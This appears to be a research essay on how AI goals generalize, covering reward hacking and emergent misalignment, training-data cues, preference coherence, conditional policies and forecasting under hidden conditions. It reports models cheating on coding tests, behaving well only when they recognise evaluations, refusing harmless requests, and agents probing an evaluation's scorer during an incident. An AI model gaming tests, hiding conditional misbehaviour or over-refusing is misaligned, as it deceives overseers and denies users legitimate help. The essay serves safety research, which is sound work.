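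The most realistic evidence comes from Anthropic's experiment with cheating on coding tasks, which MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues describe in *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (2025). Dubiński and colleagues report that inoculation reduced the wider misalignment by 75–90%, and that Anthropic has begun using inoculation to train Claude.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) replicated the main effect with Llama-3.3-70B, using 103 programming problems with incorrect tests that a model could pass only by cheating. Inoculated models cheated but became no more misaligned than models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues found no measurable benefit from inoculation in another replication, so the result may depend on the model or the wording.

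Jose and Stastny also tried to teach the model the innocent explanation beforehand by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a way to help developers find flaws. The model came to describe cheating favourably and defended this view in debate. Yet after it learned to cheat, it became more misaligned than a model that had not been trained on the documents. How a model describes a behaviour is evidently a poor guide to how learning that behaviour will change it. The documents may even have strengthened the association between cheating and misalignment that they were supposed to replace.

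### Chunks of training data

Real post-training data come in distinct parts, as do artificial fine-tuning datasets with a poisonous fish in every fifth recipe. Different teams prepare sets of examples for coding, refusals, mathematics or sympathy, and each set has its own wording and layout. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that models learn accidental connections between these surface features and the behaviour in each set. If the coding examples happen to use formal vocabulary, for instance, a model may learn to answer formal questions with code.

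An automatic search for such mistakes writes prompts with random combinations of features, scores the model's responses, and then uses the features from the worst cases more often. GPT-5.1 turned a few sentences about what to do in different weather into a program. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message from a parent who had accidentally locked a child in a room as an amusing riddle. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused a harmless programming request, apparently because it contained words such as "invoice" and "voucher".

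At the end of the search, all 75 of the prompts selected for Sonnet 4.5 led to unjustified refusals, compared with 1% for Opus 4.5. The search chose prompts that caused trouble, so these percentages don't measure how often ordinary users meet the problem. Rewording the prompts in 20 ways and sampling many answers to each lowered the failure rates only slightly, which shows that the mistakes are not one-off accidents.

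Murray and colleagues traced many of the failures in Tülu 3, whose training data is public, to particular patterns in the training examples. This is good evidence that finished models have many separate behaviours, each triggered by particular contexts. It is weaker evidence about goals, because a model could have many misplaced habits, such as writing code at the wrong moment, while pursuing the same aims throughout.

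After their models had learned to cheat, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave them ordinary safety training on prompts that resembled chat. Dubiński and colleagues report that misalignment fell to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools. The effect of the safety training was largely limited to the kind of situation it covered.

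### What the mixture appears to decide

Two of the experiments with mixed data seem to contradict each other. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment on ordinary questions when 75% of their data was insecure code, whereas Dubiński and colleagues found almost none in GPT-4o at 90%. The difference may come from the harmless data they used. Wang and colleagues mixed insecure code with secure code, so the form of a request didn't indicate which kind of answer would follow. Dubiński and colleagues mixed it with chat, so a model could fit their data by behaving badly whenever the prompt looked like a coding task.

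On this reading, the content of the bad examples influences what kind of misbehaviour a model learns, and the harmless examples influence where it appears. If a recognisable cue separates the bad examples from the harmless ones, the model can learn to behave differently depending on the cue. Without such a cue, a general change fits the data more easily. The comparison is only suggestive because the two groups also used different graders and training settings.

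A habit learned in one context can also spread to others. From GPT-5.1 onward, OpenAI's models mentioned goblins and gremlins unusually often because a reward accidentally favoured such creatures when the model used its "Nerdy" personality. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, this personality accounted for only 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins, and a feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other modes. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* reports that the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many examples with goblins and gremlins. GPT-5.5 never had the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than its predecessor. The habit probably became general because later training data contained the goblins without the Nerdy personality.

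*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) proposes that the spread of a habit also depends on how the character evoked by the training context relates to the model's default character. A habit learned by a slightly nerdier version of the Assistant might spread more easily than one learned by an openly evil character, because the nerdy version is closer to the default. The goblin case is consistent with this idea, but also with the simpler explanation that the training data no longer contained the cue.

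The recipes would allow a cleaner test of how mixing harmful and harmless data affects where misalignment appears. Researchers could train one group of models on data in which the poisonous fifth of the recipes are all fish dishes, and another group on data in which the same number of poisonous recipes are spread at random over all kinds of dishes. The format and the grader would be the same for both groups. If the fish cue confines misalignment to similar contexts, the second group should show more misalignment than the first on ordinary questions, and no extra misalignment on questions about the sea. If neither group misbehaved on ordinary questions, the number of harmless recipes would be enough to suppress the general change, with or without a cue.

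## Whether language models hold one consistent set of values

The models that misbehaved only when a prompt mentioned fish or asked for a Python string had been specially fine-tuned. Researchers have also looked for consistent values in ordinary language models. If a model holds one set of values, a single ranking of outcomes should predict its choices across topics, wordings and tasks, much as a list of scores predicted most of the choices Brown and Young's maze agents made.

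### Fitting one scale to many choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models hold one consistent set of values. They used 23 models and 500 outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid striking Earth. They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked most questions ten times and also swapped the order of the options.

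They then gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), because a model's answers to the same question can differ. In this scheme, a standard one in psychology, the probability of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

where Φ converts a position on a bell curve into a probability. If x has an average value of 2, y has an average value of 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time.

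The researchers measured coherence in several ways. They counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y and y to z, but z to x. A model that answered at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, since two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. The largest models produced cycles in less than 1% of triples. Larger models were also more decisive, and their fitted values better predicted their choices on pairs left out of the fit.

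The fitted values also predicted some free-form answers. The largest models named the option with the highest value just over 60% of the time on questions such as which painting they would save from a fire. That is less impressive than the results on pairs, but picking the best of many options is a harder test.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether the values they fitted to GPT-4o's answers depended on how the questions were worded. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, renamed the options and placed the questions inside software logs. The fitted values correlated strongly across all these versions.

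### When the format changes the answer

*Utility Engineering* claims that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two rating scales. It favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral answer, but chose "no preference" in every comparison on a five-point scale that offered it.

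GPT-4o's forced choices may still reflect a slight preference, which it sets aside when it can give the neutral answer its developers would approve of. But a forecaster who knew only the forced choices would expect the model to treat people unequally in situations where it would actually treat them equally.

Khan and colleagues gave five models 180 opinion questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the answer options or had the models reply with a number instead of words. On a 0-to-1 scale, these changes often moved a model's average answer by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between countries. In another experiment, models compared job applicants' cover letters that differed in cultural tone. Asking for reasons before the rating had a statistically significant effect on three of six cultural dimensions, and so did changing the model's role from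 hiring manager to job applicant or career coach.

These results seem to conflict with the wording checks by Mazeika and colleagues because the two groups measured different things. Mazeika and colleagues measured the correlation between two sets of values. A correlation is unaffected by any shift that applies equally to all outcomes. It also depends heavily on easy comparisons, such as a kayak against an asteroid strike, which a change of format is unlikely to reverse. Khan and colleagues measured how far answers moved, often on questions where reasonable people disagree. A model could therefore rank very good and very bad outcomes consistently but have no stable opinion on much of what lies between.

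Averaging a model's choices over both orders of the options also hides some of the instability. When undecided, GPT-4o often picked "A" regardless of which option had that label, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often picked "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference, and averaging did make the fitted values better at predicting other choices. Their interpretation is plausible, but averaging also removes one effect of context before they measure coherence.

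*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 models ranked 16 values in the abstract, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the rankings implied by their choices in 3,000 written dilemmas. It also varied whether the models could give a neutral answer. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between the two rankings was about 0.2 when the model always had to choose. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could answer "equal" or "depends" to the abstract questions, because these answers filtered out weak preferences. When the dilemmas allowed such answers too, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models, because they seldom chose a side.

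"Depends" can be a sensible answer to a moral dilemma, and an agent with a complicated but consistent rule might often give it. But an agent with a single ranking must place any two outcomes in order or call them equal. Mahajan and colleagues also added each model's own stated ranking to its instructions before presenting the dilemmas. This did not reliably bring the models' choices closer to their rankings, and it made the Claude models' choices less consistent with theirs.

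### Choices that the model has to act on

In most of these experiments, models answer questions about imaginary outcomes. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) instead had 20 models, up to GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, choose between two tasks and then start the one they chose. The tasks included questions from Quora and professional assignments from 44 occupations.

More capable models chose more coherently between questions, producing fewer cycles (the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67). Some weaker models strongly favoured whichever option came first or second, which creates cycles by itself. Without those models, the correlation was still −0.60 for questions, but it was −0.25 for professional assignments, which is indistinguishable from zero with 13 models.

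All 20 models also avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome, which their developers probably did not intend. Such a question is rated an estimated 310 Elo points lower than an otherwise similar one, so a model would pick the other question about 86% of the time. A model that put honesty and helpfulness first would have no obvious reason to do this. But the question labels came from language models that agreed only moderately with one another, and some other feature of these questions may explain the avoidance.

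*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models' preferences influence their behaviour outside the questions used to measure those preferences. For seven models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V3.2, fitted rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. The researchers fitted separate rankings for religions, animals, countries and policies, so this figure shows consistency only within each topic. According to a summary by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, the study then tried to use the models' preferences to motivate better work and found no reliable effect. The models may already have been working as well as they could, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model will work for the outcomes it ranks highly.

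Models' stated values can also differ from their choices in a consistent way. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models made nearly identical decisions across 3,000 realistic dilemmas, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models, but the values they enacted differed from the ones they declared on questionnaires. Random answering would not produce such close agreement, so the questionnaires and the dilemmas probably draw out different but stable responses. The dilemmas were written scenarios, however, and the choices had no consequences for the models.

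### Errors that repeat and errors that vary

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approached consistency through mistakes. They wanted to know whether AI systems fail by steadily pursuing a wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal. They usually gave a model each task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers scatter around that average. The researchers call the share of error due to variance "error-incoherence". A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores 0, and one whose errors all come from variance scores 1.

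Researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and multiple-choice questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. Among attempts at the same science question or software repair, the longer ones were also more incoherent, although about equally successful, so the rise cannot be fully explained by hard questions taking longer.

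Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and tended to be more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step toward the minimum of a function. Larger networks reduced bias faster than variance, so they learned the right target before they learned to approach it reliably.

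Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error due to variance, so it can rise even when the model becomes less erratic. For example, if bias² falls from 6 to 1 and variance falls from 4 to 2 in a larger model, error-incoherence rises from 40% to 67%.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently. Their results support this for long tasks that resemble the ones they tested. They are weaker evidence about goal misgeneralization, because exam questions and software repairs are close to what developers train models to do. The CoinRun agent, for example, would have shown little bias on its training levels but a great deal once the coin moved. The researchers also believe their tasks had no serious flaws in the training objective, and they worry that bias would come to dominate where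 such flaws exist.

The measure also doesn't distinguish rule-like goals from case-like ones. It compares repeated answers to one question, but the difference between these goals appears across questions. An agent with a thousand unrelated but perfectly reliable habits would have no variance, and the formula would count all its errors as bias. An agent with one short rule might still vary a lot if it applied the rule unreliably. For the science and general-knowledge questions, each repetition also came with different worked examples in the prompt, so some of the variance may be a consistent response to those examples.

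### A consistent table

Low rates of cycles are weak evidence for a compact rule, as a case with three options shows. Suppose a model prefers a kayak to a parrot, a parrot to a horse, and a kayak to a horse. Values of 3, 2 and 1 fit these choices perfectly. The model may be following a rule, such as "choose whatever needs less care", in which case it should also prefer a bicycle to a horse. But it may simply have stored three answers:

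| Choice | Stored answer |
|---|---|
| Kayak or parrot | Kayak |
| Parrot or horse | Parrot |
| Kayak or horse | Kayak |

Like the rule, this table is transitive, meaning it contains no cycles, but it has no entry for a bicycle. Six of the eight possible tables for three options are transitive.

With 500 outcomes, a table of unrelated answers would almost certainly contain many cycles, so the largest models must have something more orderly. But as with the maze agents, a list of unrelated numbers, one for each outcome, would be enough to avoid cycles. It would also be enough to predict the left-out pairs, because the outcomes in those pairs also appear in pairs the researchers used for the fit.

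Mazeika and colleagues have better evidence of compactness in their work on quantities. They found that a short formula often described how much a model valued N units of something:

U(N) = a ln N + b

Two numbers, a and b, were enough to predict the value a model placed on any quantity tested, although the researchers dropped cases that fitted poorly. In larger models, the value of a gamble was also closer to the average value of its possible results. Models therefore seem to treat quantity and probability in a fairly rule-like way, but the values of a and b for each country or person could still be a long list of separate entries.

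A model can also have several rankings, each consistent by itself. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a direction in the internal activity of Gemma-3-27B that tracks which tasks the model prefers. Adjusting activity along this direction changed the model's choices. The researchers identified the direction from the model's choices as a helpful assistant, but it also predicted and steered the model's choices as an evil character with roughly opposite preferences. The model apparently represents both characters' preferences in the same way. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a model's internal activity encodes the values they had fitted, but this does not show that the values stay the same when the character changes.

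### Inconsistency without a patchwork

Inconsistent choices are equally hard to interpret. Suppose a model has one fixed ranking but slips in a fraction e of its comparisons, independently each time. For any three options, the probability of a cycle is

e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e)

Among three options, a cycle appears when the model slips only in comparing the best and worst, or when it slips in both of the other comparisons but not that one. With slips in 10% of comparisons, 9% of triples contain a cycle, although the model's values never change.

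Larger models may be more coherent because of value systematization, or simply because they slip less often. By the formula, a fall in the rate of slips from 10% to 1% would cut cycles from 9% to about 1%. Real slips are probably more common when two options are close in value. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) treats preferences and errors of judgement together because a record of choices contains both.

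Misreading a question can produce errors that asking it repeatedly does not remove. Khan and colleagues had models answer with a number on scales that ran in either direction. A model that always treated 1 as "not important" would give the opposite of its real opinion whenever the scale began with "very important". The format would seem to have changed the model's values, when the model had only misread the scale.

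### A test with new options and new settings

An experiment could separate these explanations by repeating the same choice in many settings, such as ordinary chat, programming and work with tools. Suppose a model chooses honesty over loyalty to its user in 70% of trials. If the rate is close to 70% in every setting, a single priority with some noise explains the choices. If the model always chooses honesty in seven settings and never in the other three, noise is not a plausible explanation. The stakes would have to be the same in all settings, because a consistent agent may reasonably choose differently when more depends on the answer.

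Researchers could check for misreading by asking the model what each option would lead to, then excluding the settings in which it had misunderstood an option. They would need to ask in a separate conversation, because the cover-letter experiment showed that asking for reasons can change the choice. The model should also have to carry out what it chooses, as in the experiments by Wang, Lobanova and colleagues.

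To distinguish a rule from a long list of values, the researchers would need to hold out whole options, not just pairs. They could describe each option by a few features, such as how many people it helps and whether it involves a lie, and estimate each feature's weight from half the options. If the model has a compact rule and the researchers have listed the right features, those weights should predict its choices among the other half, including in settings not used for the estimate. A list of unrelated values would give no basis for such predictions. If the weights predicted choices among new options within each setting but differed between settings, the model would have several short criteria that different contexts activate, as shard theory expects of an agent with mature shards.

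## How confidently goal behaviour in new situations can be forecast

Even if a few feature weights predict a language model's choices in every setting researchers have tried, the model could depart from them in a new setting, because its training and tests may fit more than one goal. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) illustrates this with an invented word, "saferous", which means safe while some condition E holds and dangerous otherwise. If E held throughout training, developers who rewarded safe responses were also rewarding saferous ones, and the difference appears only when E stops holding.

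If the network already represents a condition such as "someone is grading this", "saferous" might take only slightly longer to describe than "safe", even though it can seem contrived.

### Goals that earn the same reward

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) define this problem formally in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They want to train an AI to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers cannot check. A training environment has goal-environment ambiguity between the training objective U and another goal Ũ if exactly the same policies are optimal for both under all the conditions that occur in training. An agent that pursues Ũ perfectly then earns the same training reward as one that pursues U perfectly.

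In their example, an AI learns to judge whether code is correct from an engineer's labels, all of which are right. It could learn to predict the truth or what the engineer would say. Both earn full reward, but they give different answers when the code has a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice.

Friedl and colleagues prove that training on an ambiguous environment may produce an agent that misgeneralizes its goal, provided that the training process could output any agent that performs optimally there. Real training is more likely to produce some optimal agents than others, because of tendencies such as feature bias and simplicity bias, so we can't infer from the theorem how likely the wrong goal is. They also prove a stronger result, that if the engineer makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every optimal agent will predict the engineer rather than the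 truth.

Under this strict definition, a single informative case ends the ambiguity. Moving the coin in 2% of CoinRun levels would do so, because running to the right-hand end would no longer be optimal. But Armstrong and colleagues trained an agent that still hit the coin 59% of the time when it was moved. If 2% of the training levels had moved coins, that agent would lose only about 0.8% of the available reward. Training may therefore put little pressure on a wrong goal even when the environment isn't formally ambiguous.

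### What an observer can rule out

In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, which Friedl and colleagues cite, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) asked what an observer can infer about an agent's decisions in a new environment from its behaviour in an old one. They assumed, in the observer's favour, that the agent maximizes an outcome the observer can also measure and that it correctly predicts the effects of its decisions in training. The observer doesn't know the agent's world model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what.

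The main example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In training, 40% of patients have blood pressure at a certain level. Treatment B works for all of these patients and treatment A for half of them. The AI then has to treat people whose blood pressure another drug has fixed at that level.

The training record doesn't show how the other 60% of patients would respond if a drug changed their blood pressure, so treatment B may not be the better choice, even though it looks like the obvious one. Under one world model that fits the record, B would work for 80% of all patients and A for 20%. Under another that fits equally well, A would work for 80% and B for 40%. The observer can't tell which model the AI has learned, so they can't predict its choice.

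In a simple case like this one, where the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the theorem reduces to a short condition. Let p be the share of training cases that already had the new blood pressure, and let s_A and s_B be the success rates of the treatments in those cases. To rule out A, the observer must assume that B would fail in all the other cases and that A would succeed in all of them. B must still come out ahead:

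p (s_B − s_A) > 1 − p

Here the left side is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 and the right side is 0.6, so the observer can't rule anything out. Since the success rates can't differ by more than 1, p must exceed one half for any record of behaviour to be enough. If p is 0.9, a difference of just over 11 percentage points is enough.

Seeing the agent in several environments improves forecasts, and so does knowing something about the causal structure. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can't rule out any decision. Uncertainty about the goal also makes forecasts worse. Bellot and colleagues calculate the smallest advantage that the AI might see in treatment B over treatment A, on a scale from −1 to 1. The observer can rule out A only if this figure is above zero. It is −0.4 when the observer knows the AI's goal. It falls to −0.64 if the AI has its own idea of health, which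 agrees with the measured outcome in at least 90% of the cases where that outcome is good. If the observer doesn't know how the AI's idea of health relates to the measured outcome, the figure is −1, the lowest value on the scale.

These results apply only to an agent that consistently maximizes something, so they may not cover an agent with a patchwork of responses. They also limit only what an observer can prove. A forecaster can still use probabilities to judge which world models and goals are more plausible.

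### Alice and Bob

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, deliberately built a language model in which training success says little about behaviour elsewhere. They treat the model as a mixture of conditional policies:

π_w(y | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ πᵢ(y | x)

Here πᵢ(y | x) is the probability that policy i gives response y to prompt x, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1. They propose that reinforcement learning may change the weights without changing the policies.

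In the simplest version there are two policies, Alice and Bob, and every prompt is a multiple-choice question labelled "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers correctly under label A and refuses under label B, and Bob does the opposite. The researchers fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google, on 1,500 transcripts, half from each policy. Each response began with the policy's name. After training, the model answered as Alice about half the time and as Bob otherwise.

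They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on questions with label A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of the name. The model came to answer as Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to 0 under label B. The questions were identical under both labels, so the model had not lost the ability to answer them. Training on label B had the opposite effect.

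One might expect doubling Alice's share to double accuracy under label A. Barzdukas and colleagues explain that they had measured accuracy using only the model's most likely response, which exaggerates small imbalances between the policies. When they sampled responses at random in preliminary runs, accuracy doubled from 0.30 to 0.60.

The result held for three other models. It also held, with rare exceptions, when the policies differed in the language they reasoned in (English or Chinese) rather than in the name they announced. A larger version had six labels and 20 policies, each of which answered under three labels and refused under the rest. Training on labels A, D and F selected the one policy that answered under exactly those three. Accuracy rose to about 60% under those labels and dropped to zero under the others.

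### How starting weights break a tie

Alice won because Bob earned nothing under label A. If two policies earn the same reward, their starting weights decide between them. Barzdukas and colleagues show this in a simplified model where each weight depends on an adjustable number ηᵢ, with wᵢ = e^ηᵢ / Σⱼ e^ηⱼ. Reinforcement learning changes these numbers at the rate

dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ (rᵢ − R̄)

where rᵢ is the average training reward of policy i and R̄ is that of the whole mixture. The bracket is the same for two policies with equal reward. But the model expresses the policy with more weight more often, so reward reinforces it more often, and its lead grows.

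For example, suppose that a safe policy and a saferous one both earn a reward of 1 in training, while an unhelpful policy earns 0. The equation gives these weights as training proceeds:

| Stage of training | Safe | Saferous | Unhelpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Unhelpful policy down to 10% | 69% | 21% | 10% |
| Unhelpful policy down to 1% | 88% | 11% | 1% |

The safe policy ends with less weight than it had at the start, although it earned full reward throughout. If the other policy had started with 40% and the safe policy with 20%, the other policy would have ended with 88%. How much the lead grows depends on the learning rule. Under natural gradient ascent, another rule the researchers discuss, the two policies would keep their original ratio of two to one. Under either rule, the starting weights determine which policy dominates, and in a real language model those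 weights are set by pre-training and earlier fine-tuning.

A further experiment is consistent with this. Questions were labelled with years, and each of three policies answered questions up to its own cut-off year and refused later ones. In the fine-tuning data, 80% of transcripts came from the policy that stopped at 2024, 15% from the one that stopped at 2025 and 5% from the one that stopped at 2026. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025. The 2025 and 2026 policies both answer such questions, but the 2025 policy, which had the larger starting share of the two, came to account for 81% of responses.

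Training on 2026 questions then brought the last policy to 96% accuracy. Accuracy on 2027 questions stayed at zero throughout because none of the policies answered them. A developer who retrained such a model on recent tasks every year would see it succeed each time, then fail on the following year's tasks.

Barzdukas and colleagues call their constructions an existence proof. They wrote the policies, attached the labels and chose the proportions, so their success shows that this kind of failure is possible but not how common it is. To estimate its frequency, researchers would need to sample ordinary training runs and count how many produced such a conditional policy. Conditional misalignment is somewhat closer to ordinary training because nobody wrote out the resulting policies in full, but researchers still chose data with a recognisable cue.

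### Three tests or three hundred

The number of tests a forecaster needs depends on the form of the goal. Suppose that training always rewarded an agent for reaching a place with eight features, such as a coin, a tall wall and a green background, and that the agent has learned to seek exactly one of them. This gives eight candidate rules. The forecaster can build three levels that divide the features between the left and right ends:

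| Test | Features at the left end | Features at the right end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 5, 6, 7, 8 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 3, 4, 7, 8 |
| 3 | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 2, 4, 6, 8 |

Each result eliminates half of the remaining candidates. An agent that goes left, then right, then left must be seeking feature 3. If the agent follows its rule in only 90% of trials, running each of the three tests once will identify the correct feature 73% of the time. Running each test five times and taking the majority result raises this to 97%.

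The forecaster will identify one of the eight features from these tests even if the agent is pursuing a ninth or has no rule at all. To check the result, the forecaster needs to use the identified rule to predict the agent's behaviour in further tests before running them.

If the agent has a patchwork of responses, a few results reveal little about the rest, and the forecaster has to sample. Suppose the agent fails in a fraction f of situations. The probability that it passes n tests drawn at random is (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1% and n = 300,

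0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

An agent that fails at least 1% of the time would pass 300 tests in a row less than 5% of the time, so after 300 tests without a failure, the forecaster can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. A bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and 0.01% takes about 30,000.

This calculation needs no assumption about the agent's goal, but it applies only to the distribution that the tests came from. If 5% of real use involves situations of a kind the tests never sampled, and the agent always fails in them, the overall failure rate could be almost 6%. More tests from the same source would not reveal the problem. They also would not help if the agent behaves well only when it recognises a test. Barzdukas and colleagues point to extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial evaluations from real use.

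### A forecast under two pictures

A forecaster who doesn't know whether an agent has a rule or a patchwork should work out the chance of failure under each possibility, h, and weight the results by how probable the possibilities are:

P(failure) = Σₕ P(h) · P(failure | h)

Suppose an agent has passed 300 ordinary tests, and three more tests have picked out a harmless rule. A forecaster gives a 45% chance each to the agent following this rule and to it having a patchwork. The remaining 10% goes to the agent following the same rule only until some condition stops holding.

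The forecaster now runs five further checks in unusual settings, and the agent does what the rule predicts every time. Both versions of the rule were certain to pass. A patchwork might pass each check with a probability of 80%, since many unusual settings still resemble training, and all five with a probability of 33%. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of passing, and rescaling so that they add up to 100%, gives the third column of this table:

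| What the agent learned | Before the checks | After the checks | Chance of failure in a new situation where the condition no longer holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The identified rule | 45% | 65% | 1% |
| A patchwork | 45% | 21% | 30% |
| The rule with a hidden condition | 10% | 14% | 100% |

The overall chance of failure in the new situation is about 21%, compared with a bound of about 1% in ordinary use. A forecaster who relied only on the most probable explanation would have predicted 1% for both. Almost all the risk comes from the two less likely explanations.

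The checks counted against the patchwork but not against the hidden condition, which held in all of them, so the hidden condition became more probable. Only a test in which the condition fails could count against the hidden-condition explanation, and to design one the forecaster has to guess what the condition might be. The 30% for the patchwork is also a judgement, since no test sampled situations like the new one. If that figure could be anywhere from 5% to 60%, the overall forecast ranges from 16% to 28%.

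Random tests put an upper bound on the failure rate in ordinary use, whichever explanation is true, but tests designed to separate the explanations improve the forecast for new situations. An agent about to face unfamiliar work therefore needs more tests of this kind, even if it has already passed thousands of random ones.

### Training history, behaviour and internals

The starting probabilities in this example are invented. In practice, a forecaster would have to base them on what they know about the agent's training, behaviour or internal workings. In the Alice and Bob model, the forecast depends heavily on which of these is available. A developer who knew only about the final stage, which rewarded correct answers, would expect better answers under both labels. Someone who had also seen the earlier transcripts could predict the refusals. An evaluator who knew nothing about the training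 would discover the refusals by asking a single question under label B, but might never think to use that label.

When a new situation resembles the tested ones, observed behaviour is the most direct evidence of what an AI will do. Among the maze agents that Brown and Young trained, an agent's observed choices predicted its other choices better than its training history did. But in their research agenda, *Developmental Cognitive Interpretability* (2026), Brown and Young warn that quite different motives can produce the same behaviour. An AI may behave well because it has the intended values, or because it wants to gain influence once it is deployed.

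Looking inside the network could help distinguish motives that lead to the same behaviour. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility result applies only to training methods that give feedback on behaviour alone, and they suggest also using internal evidence as feedback. In GPT-4o, the toxic persona feature gave earlier warning than behavioural tests, but it would not have been enough to forecast how a particular model would misbehave. Brown and Young doubt that researchers will fully understand networks at this level soon enough if AI advances quickly.

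Their own proposal is to forecast from training history, by modelling how values and motives develop from one stage of training to the next. It rests on four assumptions:

1. Behaviour off-distribution has some structure.
2. A few interpretable quantities, such as the values an agent places on objects, capture that structure.
3. Information about training is enough to predict those quantities.
4. Relationships learned from some agents also hold for similar agents with different training, and in different situations.

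Brown and Young's method for the maze agents, latent policy gradients, gave some support to all four. For language models, they see evidence for the first two, though they acknowledge that these models' behaviour can vary greatly with context. They say nobody has directly demonstrated the last two. The indirect evidence includes scaling laws, which use facts about a model's training, such as the amount of data, to predict its average error in predicting text. That is encouraging, but predicting average error is much easier than predicting which of two equally rewarded goals a model will adopt.

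Forecasting from history is the only one of these methods that developers could use before they train a model, which would let them change the training if the forecast is bad. But Brown and Young fitted their method to hundreds of small agents, and training that many large language models would be extremely expensive. They plan to start with simple forms of character training and to predict how models rank values when forced to choose between them.

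A forecaster can combine the three kinds of evidence. Training history can suggest which goals are plausible and how much weight to give each at first, and the forecaster can then revise those weights using behavioural tests. Internal evidence would be most valuable for hidden conditions, where further tests may not change the forecast. If a network represents whether it is being tested and uses that information to choose its actions, the forecaster would have a reason to raise the 10%.

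### Agents that studied their scorer

Staff of the AI-testing organisation METR and of Redwood Research investigated OpenAI agents that attacked the company Hugging Face in July (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how an evaluation's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

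This behaviour could come from a general goal, such as getting a high score from whatever grades the agents' work. The agents should then be similarly interested in graders outside evaluations, such as a customer's acceptance tests or a company's performance measures. They might do honest work wherever that was the easiest way to score well, so a long record of good service would be weak evidence of what they would do when honest work could not succeed.

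Alternatively, the agents may have learned a habit specific to evaluations. The behaviour should then return in tasks that resemble the original one and become rarer as tasks differ more from it, even if a grader is present. Ordinary office work with an automated grader would be fairly safe, but a new evaluation with a similar format would not.

Developers could test these predictions in harmless simulations that vary the grader and the setting separately. One task would be ordinary office work scored by an automated grader. Another would look like the original evaluation but have no grader, and its instructions would say so. An agent with the general goal should investigate the grader in the first task and have little reason to look for one in the second. An agent with the habit should do the reverse. The second task would be informative only if the agent believed the instructions, since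 an agent that suspected a hidden grader might look for it whether it had the goal or the habit.

METR wants investigations of serious incidents to establish which motives were involved and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It also wants outside experts to be able to run the models involved and analyse their training data. These experts could use the models alone to test whether the behaviour depends on the grader or the setting, and the training data would also let them check whether earlier tasks had rewarded attention to graders in general or only in evaluations of this type.
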